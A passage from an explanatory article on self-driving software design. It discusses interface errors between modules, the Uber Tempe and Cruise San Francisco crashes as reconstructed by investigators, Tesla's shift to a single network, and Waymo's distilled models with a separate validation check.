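where $\rho$ measures how far the two errors go together, from −1 to 1. Neither module can report $\rho$, because it belongs to the pair. A planner that assumes $\rho = 0$ expects an error of 0.67 metres after three seconds. If $\rho$ is really 0.9, the error is 0.88 metres, and a range that should contain the obstacle 95% of the time contains it only 86% of the time. In Baral's simulation, collisions then rose from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 crossings, compared with a planner that knew the true value.

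In the opposite case, with $\rho$ at −0.9, the planner that assumed independence was too cautious and collided only 1.7 times per 10,000 crossings. Giving it the correct value cut its waiting time by more than a third but raised collisions to 164 per 10,000, because its rule allowed it to proceed whenever the estimated risk was below 5%. The more accurate interface made the robot more dangerous, and a stricter rule would be needed to fix that. Engineers can estimate $\rho$ by recording both modules' errors at the same moments. In this simple simulation 250 recordings were usually enough, but a real stack has many more modules and less regular errors.

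*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested the same planner in simulated driving with two predictors of other vehicles' paths. The predictor with the larger position error over eight seconds (5.70 metres against 4.71) produced much better driving, with a score of 0.79 against 0.55. Shah and colleagues credit its better estimates of uncertainty, since it assigned higher probability to what the other vehicles did, but the two predictors had the same calibration error, 0.13. A third, crude predictor, which assumed that every vehicle would keep its present speed and direction, scored 0.72, although its uncertainty estimates were by far the worst. None of these measures of the predictors ranked all three in the order of their driving scores.

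### Training for the final result

A more direct remedy is to change what the upstream model trains on. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared nine detectors and found that higher standard scores did not necessarily bring better results on measures of safety. Adding a safety-focused training penalty to a model that covers both perception and planning cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

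End-to-end training goes further. In the depth experiment, it could have made the depth model give more weight to distant cars. Wu and colleagues doubt it will always be possible. An outside supplier may own one of the models, two models may run on incompatible software, or a single upstream model may serve hundreds of others with different requirements.

Those needs can conflict even inside one network. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) treats perception and planning as competing for the same parameters in a driving model, and reports better driving after training separate sets for the two tasks and merging them. In *DriveRX* (2025), by contrast, joint training beat separate training on all four driving tasks, including perception (32.88 against 24.73). But that test used another AI model to grade written answers about driving scenes,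 so it didn't measure driving itself.

With joint training, engineers still have to choose how to score the final action. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) further trained a released driving planner to raise the score of its complete planned trajectories, which went from 0.698 to 0.809. But in simulated driving, the planner's success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. A car follows only the first part of each trajectory before it plans again, so it repeats a slight error in starting speed with every new plan, even though that error barely affects the score of the whole trajectory. When Zhu and colleagues instead scored the movement that results from repeated planning, and rewarded starting speeds close to those of human drivers, the success rate rose to 95.2%.

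## Two crashes traced to the connections between components

Investigators of two crashes on public roads used the cars' records to trace, almost moment by moment, how each car's driving system lost information between its components. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. Each car's sensors had detected the woman seconds before the impact.

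Some failures were errors by a single component. Others occurred at an interface that discarded information, or came from rules that were reasonable alone but harmful in combination with other parts. People and companies also made mistakes, and the official probable cause of the Tempe crash was human error.

### Tempe: a label that kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a street with working street lights. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road ahead, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed what the software had done, and the times and labels below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental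 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
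| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The car's sensors detected the object more than five seconds before the crash, but until the last second and a half, the software predicted that the object would stay out of the car's path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a companion document, explains how the predictions arose. The software gave each object a label, which usually determined its goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of moving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The predictor combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its previous positions. But whenever the label changed, the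 software stopped using the old history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. Most of the "stationary" entries in the table follow a change of label.

The discarded history would have helped predict the woman's path. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the edge of the median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, with the car still 74 metres away, she had just entered the left through lane, roughly 3 metres farther across the road. At that pace she would reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the records show her partly in it at 1.5 seconds. A straight-line forecast made at the 3.9-second mark would have been almost exactly right.

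The classifier never labelled her a pedestrian. Any classifier makes such errors, and a person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify. The interface made the error much worse because the software discarded its record of her movement when her label changed, even though her positions did not depend on the label.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same just long enough for a little new history to build up, but the predictor still projected her path along the lane because that was the goal assigned to a vehicle or bicycle. The correct label would not have solved everything either, because the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from the person's observed speed, and only while the label "pedestrian" persisted. Yet Uber's operators told the NTSB that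 they routinely met people crossing between intersections, and their training prepared them for it.

### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around an object it treated as stationary. Three-tenths of a second later, it identified the object as a bicycle in the car's lane, and the plan no longer worked.

Uber's software now classed the situation as an emergency, meaning one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the force of gravity) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her. Uber had introduced the delay because the experimental software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist,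 and the company wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response.

Once the delay ended, a second rule allowed the software to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software could not avoid a collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

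The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, since experimental software is bound to raise false alarms. The delay contributed to the harm because the predictor detected the danger so late that the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. The rule against braking to soften a collision then prevented any hard braking.

The information lost earlier mattered far more than the one-second delay, and removing the delay alone would not have saved her. The car had about 22 metres to go when the delay began, and the software could increase the braking only gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, it could have stopped within the same limits in a little over 40 of the 74 metres available.

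The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software took control. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general result. In that test, the standard system on the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed the car significantly.

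### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

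The investigators also faulted Uber. People are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, an effect called automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It recorded its operators on camera but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though its reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The testing division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB says weak oversight by Arizona also contributed to the crash, as did the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

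The braking rule assumed that an attentive person would act when the software did not, but Uber's management decisions made that less likely. A diagram of the software would have shown the rule but not how weak this assumption had become.

### San Francisco: two forecasts that nobody compared

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal and paused in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) then filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with officials.

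This evidence is less independent than the Tempe investigation. Stanford CIS (2024), a university law centre, notes that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted.

Cruise's software had labelled the woman correctly and tracked her for more than half a minute. Taken together, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan had also become consistent with a collision between them. But according to Exponent, the software checked each path only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route and did not consider what would happen if the woman and the Nissan collided.

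The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. For most of that time the Cruise car accelerated slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Exponent concludes that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. Its own figures make that doubtful, because the car could have avoided hitting her by requesting braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact, more than two seconds after the Nissan struck her.

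The comparison with a human driver is more convincing. A person typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping would have taken at least another second, so a reasonable driver probably could not have avoided her. Software can respond much faster. It is debatable whether a car should brake hard for every collision in a neighbouring lane, but this car had time to.

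### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software labeled and tracked her only intermittently. Its last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the second collision. About 0.25 seconds before that collision, the software began to brake and steer because it had detected occupied space ahead. This detection, like the raw obstacle points in Autoware, didn't depend on identifying the object. It came too late to have much effect, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

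A separate collision-detection component then had to work out which side of the car had made contact, using tracking information from just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that supplied this component could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the neighbouring lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, and the component recorded a side impact.

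The car had therefore braked for something in front of it and, a fraction of a second later, recorded a collision at its side. The unredacted parts of the analysis don't show whether the collision detector received the signal about occupied space. Either the interface left out that signal, which was the most useful information available, or the detector received it and gave it less weight than a poor track.

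Flickering labels played a large part in the Tempe crash, but they did not affect what the Cruise car did after the impact. Its collision rules treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, the category for people outside vehicles, so an unknown object got the same response as a pedestrian. Cruise's engineers had protected this part of the stack against a wrong label, but not against a wrong position.

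### Pulling over with a person under the car

The car's response depended on the type of impact. It would have made an emergency stop if it had classified this collision as frontal. Because it classified the collision as a side impact, it began a milder response, in which a car drives to the outermost lane before stopping. This makes sense after a scrape along a door, when a car stopped in moving traffic could cause another crash.

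The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't classify the position as a suitable place to stop. After a pause of less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the woman underneath.

A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them, and the car kept moving. It finally stopped because a check on its wheels found that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction that required an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the collision.

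Exponent calls the car's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of this second movement, and the mislabelled map a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the other error, since it already met the condition for the milder stop. Because of the two errors, the car followed its rule about pulling over and moved. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

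### What the Cruise investigations left out

The police held the Nissan's driver, who fled, most responsible for the first collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's response. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff intended to rely on a full video of the crash to show what had happened, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the playback in three of the meetings, and the staff did not point out the dragging to the state and federal vehicle regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but found no proof of intent to mislead them.

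After the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

None of this caused the woman's injuries. The organisational causes of the crash itself are harder to find, because Exponent's and Quinn Emanuel's assignments both excluded Cruise's wider safety processes. Neither firm explains how the wrong lane edge got into the map, who approved the rule for pulling over, or whether anyone had tested the collision detector with a person lying on the road. The NTSB investigated such questions about Uber and found serious failings. The Cruise crash may look more technical than the Tempe crash only because nobody published answers to these questions about Cruise.

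### Would a single general model have done better?

In Tempe, a network that went directly from sensor data to movement could have avoided the failure that erased the woman's history, because such a network has no list of labels that everything later depends on. If its input covered the previous few seconds, that input would have included her steady movement across the road, regardless of what type of object she was.

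But Uber also repaired the fault and kept its stack. The revised software kept an object's history when the label changed, and it allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber ran a version from September 2018 on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result deserves some caution, since Uber ran the test itself, used a crash its engineers had studied for months, and had changed many things at once. It still suggests that the loss came from the design of one interface rather than from dividing the work among components.

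A single network would have had difficulties too. It might have had few training examples of someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road. If it relied on cameras alone, it might also have had less time to react. The woman becomes visible in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, while Uber's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before. The NTSB notes, however, that the street looked considerably brighter to the eye than in one of the recordings. If the network had produced false alarms, Uber could have added the same one-second delay before braking, and the operator could still have been looking at her phone.

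In San Francisco, the images of the woman's legs were enough to justify staying still. A network with access to those images and a memory of the previous few seconds could in principle have used them. But it would have needed training examples, and ordinary driving recordings contain almost none of a person trapped under the car. Simulated examples might fill the gap. Engineers might also prefer a written rule for such a rare and serious case, for example that the car must not move after hitting a person until someone has checked around it. A stack could follow that rule too, but the car would block a lane more often.

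Neither investigation tested a single general model on the recorded data. Such a test could show whether a given network would have braked in Tempe or stayed still in San Francisco, but not what new crashes it would cause elsewhere. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal trip, and the San Francisco crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. Because such crashes are so rare, it would take many millions of miles of comparable driving to tell which design is safer.

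## Tesla: from dozens of networks to one

In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot software contained dozens of neural networks joined by ordinary code. Tesla says that since 2024, a single large network has turned camera video into steering and acceleration in its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Customers have driven billions of miles with Tesla's driving software, but human drivers supervised nearly all of those miles. Tesla also changed more than the architecture, so the mileage is limited evidence of which design works better.

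### Forty-eight networks

In 2019, Autopilot could keep a car in its lane and away from the car ahead, change lanes on highways, and drive an empty car across a car park to its owner. It relied mainly on eight cameras and had no lidar. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described the software in *PyTorch at Tesla*, a 2019 conference talk. A full build contained 48 networks, which together made 1,000 predictions. Training them all took 70,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or a year on a machine with eight such processors. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reported the same three numbers from the talk.

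The 1,000 are output tensors, blocks of numbers such as a map of the road edges in one image, so the figure comparable to Apollo's 28 models is Tesla's 48 networks.

These networks had to cover almost 100 tasks, including detecting lane lines, traffic lights, other cars and kerbs. In many of the networks, a large trunk processed the camera image into features, and small branches, or heads, each used those features for one task. Tesla called this design a HydraNet, after the many-headed serpent of Greek myth.

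The trunk does most of the computing, so sharing it greatly reduces the total. Suppose a trunk takes 10 milliseconds to process an image and each head takes 1. Twenty separate networks, each with its own trunk and head, would take 220 milliseconds on one processor, while one trunk with twenty heads would take 30. Karpathy said that Tesla could not run a separate network for every task. Sharing can also help a task with few training examples, because its head can use features that the trunk learned from other tasks.

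Tesla was already replacing some of its glue code with a learned network. For Smart Summon, it had found the road edges in each camera image, then projected them onto a grid seen from above and stitched them together across cameras and over time. In the newer design, the features from several HydraNets went into another network, which predicted the layout from above. Karpathy pointed out that this stitching no longer happened in C++, the language of Tesla's hand-written code. The newer design was harder to train because each training step had to hold 4,096 images in memory at once (8 cameras × 16 moments in time × 32 examples).

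### How tasks that share a trunk interfere

When engineers train a trunk for one task, they change the features that every other head receives. Training usually minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all the tasks:

$$L = \alpha\, l_1 + \beta\, l_2 + \dots + \zeta\, l_P$$

where $l_1$ to $l_P$ are the errors on the $P$ tasks and the Greek letters are weights that engineers choose. Suppose that a small change to one number in the trunk would cut the lane-line error by 0.3 but raise the traffic-light error by 0.2. With equal weights, the total falls by 0.1, so training makes the change and the traffic-light head gets worse. If engineers double the weight on traffic lights, the total would rise by 0.1, and training leaves the number alone. Somebody has to decide which task matters more.

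*Multi-Output / Multi-Task learning*, a set of study notes that draws on a talk by Karpathy, lists further difficulties. Easy tasks finish learning before hard ones, so no single stopping point suits them all. Fine-tuning takes a lot of resources because engineers have to retrain the whole model. A specialist who adjusts one part of a shared network can also worsen a colleague's results.

A bigger trunk reduces the conflict between tasks, but according to Hazy Research's *When Multi-Task Learning Works* (2020), a trunk that is too large can memorise each task separately. The tasks then neither interfere with nor help one another.

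This entanglement differs from the one in *Fixes That Fail*, where a new depth model harmed the detectors that used its output. Two heads of a HydraNet can harm each other even though neither uses the other's output. Engineers can protect the other heads by freezing the shared trunk and retraining just one head, but then the trunk's features can't improve. In 2019 Tesla relied mostly on testing. Karpathy said none of the 1,000 predictions could ever be allowed to get worse, and his team had automated much of the checking, along with the setting of cut-off values.

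### Version 12

Tesla announced in 2023 that it would switch to an approach like Wayve's single network (Fortune, 2025). In a keynote that June, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, still treated occupied space, lanes and other road users as separate topics.

FSD version 12 followed in 2024. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as the first version in which one network replaced the whole stack from camera to steering, along with thousands of lines of rule-based C++. Tesla has not opened its code, so outsiders can't check that description the way Peng and colleagues checked Apollo. A safer claim is that a learned network replaced most of the hand-written driving rules.

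According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, networks of this kind usually train in two stages. They first learn to imitate good human drivers. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe and smooth driving in situations where imitation did badly, including simulated ones.

Early camera-to-steering networks had too few recordings to train on, a problem Tesla is unusually well placed to avoid. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) estimates that the fleet does about 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla doesn't collect it all. Programs in the cars pick out rarer events, such as a fire engine crossing the road.

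### Elluswamy's reasons

In an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy conceded that the old approach was much easier to debug, which was its main attraction. But he objected that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. Passengers dislike both extremes, and the right balance changes with speed and situation.

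His favourite example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, and a rule against puddles would send it into the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. In his video, the view is clear and the car goes around the puddle.

He also argued that the boundary between perception and planning is poorly defined and that information, especially about uncertainty, gets lost there. In another video, one car waits for some chickens to cross, including a straggler, and a second car backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. The two cases differ in small movements of the birds' legs, and he joked that engineers of a conventional stack would need a chicken-leg detector to tell them apart.

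His last point was that a single network does about the same amount of computing for each command, while code that branches takes longer in some situations than in others. Consistent timing matters because Tesla's software issues a command 36 times a second.

Neither example requires a single network. The puddle is a good reason to learn the planner from human driving, but a modular stack can include a learned planner, as Autoware does with its optional one. The chickens show the problem with passing only boxes and labels between components, which jointly trained modules that exchange learned features, like those in UniAD, would also avoid. Waymo, which kept separate modules, disagrees with Tesla. Its co-chief executive told Understanding AI that a monolithic design is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

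In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the earlier one, Elluswamy added that a network with enough capacity avoids the cycle in which fixing one problem causes another. He accepted that Tesla still needed thorough evaluation to catch such cycles. Tesla's HydraNets are a reason to doubt his claim, since these cycles can arise when tasks share a network.

### What is known about the present system

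Elluswamy has outlined the network in talks. It takes in video from the cameras, the car's speed and other motion, navigation instructions, maps and sound. In his illustration, 30 seconds of this input amounts to about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, which the network has to reduce to two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. The network could learn a false connection, for instance between braking and branches moving in the wind.

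The network can also produce auxiliary outputs, such as vehicle positions, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, and explanations in ordinary language. These outputs help the network learn the right connections during training. Engineers can detach them when the car drives, or use them to look for the cause of a mistake.

This recovers only part of what Tesla lost when it gave up modules. In a conventional stack, the planner has to work from the reported colour of a traffic light. In Tesla's network, an auxiliary output might correctly report red while the steering and acceleration outputs drive the car through the crossing. The auxiliary output shows that the information was available somewhere in the network, but doesn't prove that it affected the driving.

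Each car has two main chips with separate power supplies, and each chip runs a copy of the networks. The copies check each other, and either chip can drive if the other fails. This is a sensible defence against broken hardware, but if the copies are identical and receive the same images, a mistake the network has learned will appear in both, and the check won't catch it. Elluswamy also said that Tesla uses both chips together for "higher levels of intelligence" when both work. He did not explain how much ability the car loses when only one works.

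"One network" probably oversimplifies what runs in the car. Elluswamy mentioned an audio model for sirens. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "degradation detection system" that should warn the driver when glare or fog impairs the cameras, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Nebot and Berrio Perez think the latest version may combine several models, and Understanding AI suspects that Tesla plays down the system's modularity for marketing reasons. Tesla has not said publicly how much hand-written code remains, or whether any of it can override the network.

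### Investigations, recalls and crashes

In late 2026, the FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is still a Level 2 system, meaning that the driver remains responsible and must supervise it, ready to take over at any moment. Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service, which Elluswamy said in June was operating in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and, by then, nine crashes, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, that step means the agency has found enough to suggest a significant safety problem. Investigators had evidence that the degradation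 system sometimes failed to warn drivers, or warned them too late. In some cases FSD never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it.

Another NHTSA investigation, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles with FSD and concerns traffic violations. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. These figures come from Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. NHTSA also planned to look at railway crossings. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) gives a single driver's account, from August 2026, that version 14.3.7, then the latest version, failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train.

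Tesla's recall of about 2.03 million vehicles came in late 2023, before version 12, so it can't count as evidence about the single network.

Individual crashes are hard to interpret. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was on when a car killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey, but the headline doesn't specify whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths found in federal filings and noted how much information was redacted.

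There is even less public evidence about the driverless taxis. In October 2026, NHTSA began to review a petition that accuses them of speeding in school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, counts three videos and four incidents in the file, with no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. It estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, though Lambert suspects that many of them are registered but not in service. In June, volunteers had counted only a few dozen active cars. A crash rate can't be calculated without a reliable number of cars or miles.

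### Why supervised miles can't be compared with driverless ones

Tesla's headline claim is that driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving manually with the car's active safety features on. Elluswamy made this claim in June 2026, citing more than 10 billion miles, and said it held on both highways and city streets. He did not say how many of those miles came before version 12.

Outside tallies don't confirm or refute this. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* cites a website's count, as of November 2025, of 65 fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, and a law firm's count of about 2,732 crashes of all kinds from 2019 to 2025. Both counts relied on NHTSA's reports and combined the two systems. Neither adjusts for distance driven. BGR also notes criticism of Tesla's method.

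Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the software on its own would crash once every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99 out of 100 of those crashes. Supervised cars would then crash once every 5 million miles. If people driving by hand crash once every 2.5 million miles, FSD looks twice as safe, but without a supervisor the same software would crash 50 times as often as a human driver. Software that crashed only once every 5 million miles without driver intervention would produce the same supervised record.

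Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, so the harder miles count as manual driving. A supervisor can also cause harm by taking over wrongly or by trusting the software too much, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

Driverless miles avoid some of these problems but have others. Tesla's taxis operate in a few chosen cities, and the company started the service with remote staff who could intervene. A low crash rate in those cities would not show that the same software could drive unsupervised anywhere in the country.

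### Architecture, cameras or data

Tesla has shown that a system built around one large learned network can run on a computer in an ordinary car and do most of the driving on many kinds of road. In June 2026, Elluswamy said 1.3 million vehicles had the software. Few people would have predicted such a system from the camera-to-steering networks of ten years earlier. The system's success doesn't show that one network drives more safely than several would.

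The crashes in glare and fog probably have more to do with cameras than with architecture. A stack of component models using the same blinded cameras would also struggle, and a single network with radar might not. The red-light cases could be more informative about architecture, since a stack can contain a written rule that the car must stop at red. But the published reports don't show whether the network failed to recognise the red light or recognised it and drove on anyway, and Apollo's recogniser could misread a light too.

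The causes of Tesla's successes are just as hard to identify. Elluswamy says that FSD coped with difficult Chinese roads before Tesla had any training data from China, and he credits the design, but the enormous amount of data from elsewhere might explain it equally well. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular stacks by 2024–2025, but the Tesla and Waymo cars they compare have different sensors.

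Tesla could compare its last modular version with a single network more fairly than anyone else could. Its learned simulator generates video for all eight cameras, and the company already uses it to replay old mistakes with new networks. Engineers could run both versions through the same simulated scenes, with no human to step in. Both would need to be trained on the same recordings, or the newer one would do better partly because it had more data.

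## Waymo: fewer, larger models and a separate check

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has also cut the number of models in its cars, but not to a single model. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, the company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and at first relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect green lights. In August 2026, Waymo called this approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes "unmaintainable at scale". It now uses a few large models, plus a separate system that checks each planned path before the car follows it.

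Waymo argues that larger models can learn from data which details of a scene matter, whereas small modules depend on what engineers thought to include. Apollo's 28 models and their many cut-off values give some idea of the upkeep Waymo wanted to avoid.

### From sensors to a path

In December 2025, Waymo described the main parts of its driving model, which include two encoders that run in parallel. An encoder is a network that turns raw data into a more compact description.

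The fast component, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It matches lidar distances to points in the camera images so that it can place each object precisely in three dimensions. This component has to react if a child steps out from behind a parked car. "Milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI.

The slow one is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general AI model, then trained it further on driving data. It interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lane beside it is clear. The fast encoder would find room to pass, but the vision-language model can recognise that passing a fire is a bad idea and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. It can't drive the car itself, because such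 models respond too slowly and estimate distances poorly.

Both encoders feed a network called the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map of the surroundings and generates a path for the car. Autoware gives these jobs to separate components. Waymo's validation layer, a separate system, then checks the path and accepts or blocks it before the car follows it.

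During training, errors in the decoder's output flow back to both encoders, so this is a jointly trained stack with a few large parts.

### Why the parts exchange two kinds of information

Like UniAD's modules, the encoder passes on learned features as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Waymo has published few details, but Understanding AI suspects that these vectors resemble those in MoST, a Waymo research system from 2024. MoST gives each object a vector, and training determines what the vector records. For a pedestrian, it might include the positions of the head, arms and legs. This could help with the man on crutches, whom Autoware would describe to its planner only as a "pedestrian".

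The encoder also produces a readable list of objects with their positions and types, much like Autoware's. Waymo gives three uses for it. The validation layer can compare a proposed path with the listed objects. The simulator can build a scene from the list with little computation, since moving a cyclist two metres to the left means changing a couple of numbers rather than redrawing every camera image. A program that grades the driving can measure how close the car came to the cyclist, which would be hard to work out from a learned vector.

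Tesla's network can also produce readable outputs, but engineers can detach them when the car drives. Waymo's design uses them during driving. If the list contains a pedestrian and the decoder plans a path through her, the validation layer has the information it needs to block that path. If the encoder missed her, she will probably be absent from both the list and the vectors, so the list won't help.

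### Training small models to copy large ones

Waymo's largest models don't fit on a car's computer, so the company uses a method called distillation. It first trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction and the teacher gives a 70% probability that he will go straight on, 25% that he will turn left and 5% that he will stop. In the recording he went straight on. A student that learned only from this recording would get the best score by being certain that he would. With distillation, its score depends on how well its probabilities $s_i$ match the teacher's probabilities $t_i$. Waymo has not published its own formula, but a common one is

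$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i$$

where a lower $L$ is better. A student that copies the teacher exactly gets 0.75. One that gives 98% to going straight and 1% to each alternative gets 1.40, even though its favourite outcome was the one that occurred. The student therefore learns from a single example that a left turn was a real possibility. Without a teacher, it would need many recordings of similar moments to learn the same thing. It can also inherit the teacher's mistakes.

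Waymo uses distillation for three programs: the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, which looks for poor driving in recordings from the road and simulation. When the Critic flags a mistake, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the Driver on it and tests the result in the Simulator. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But all three programs derive from the same foundation model. If that model doesn't recognise a pattern of cones as a closed lane, the Critic may fail to flag a car that drives through it. Waymo also relies on human experts to judge whether new software is ready, and they should catch some of these shared mistakes.

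### How much a second check can help

According to Waymo, the validation layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", so it is more than a set of fixed rules.

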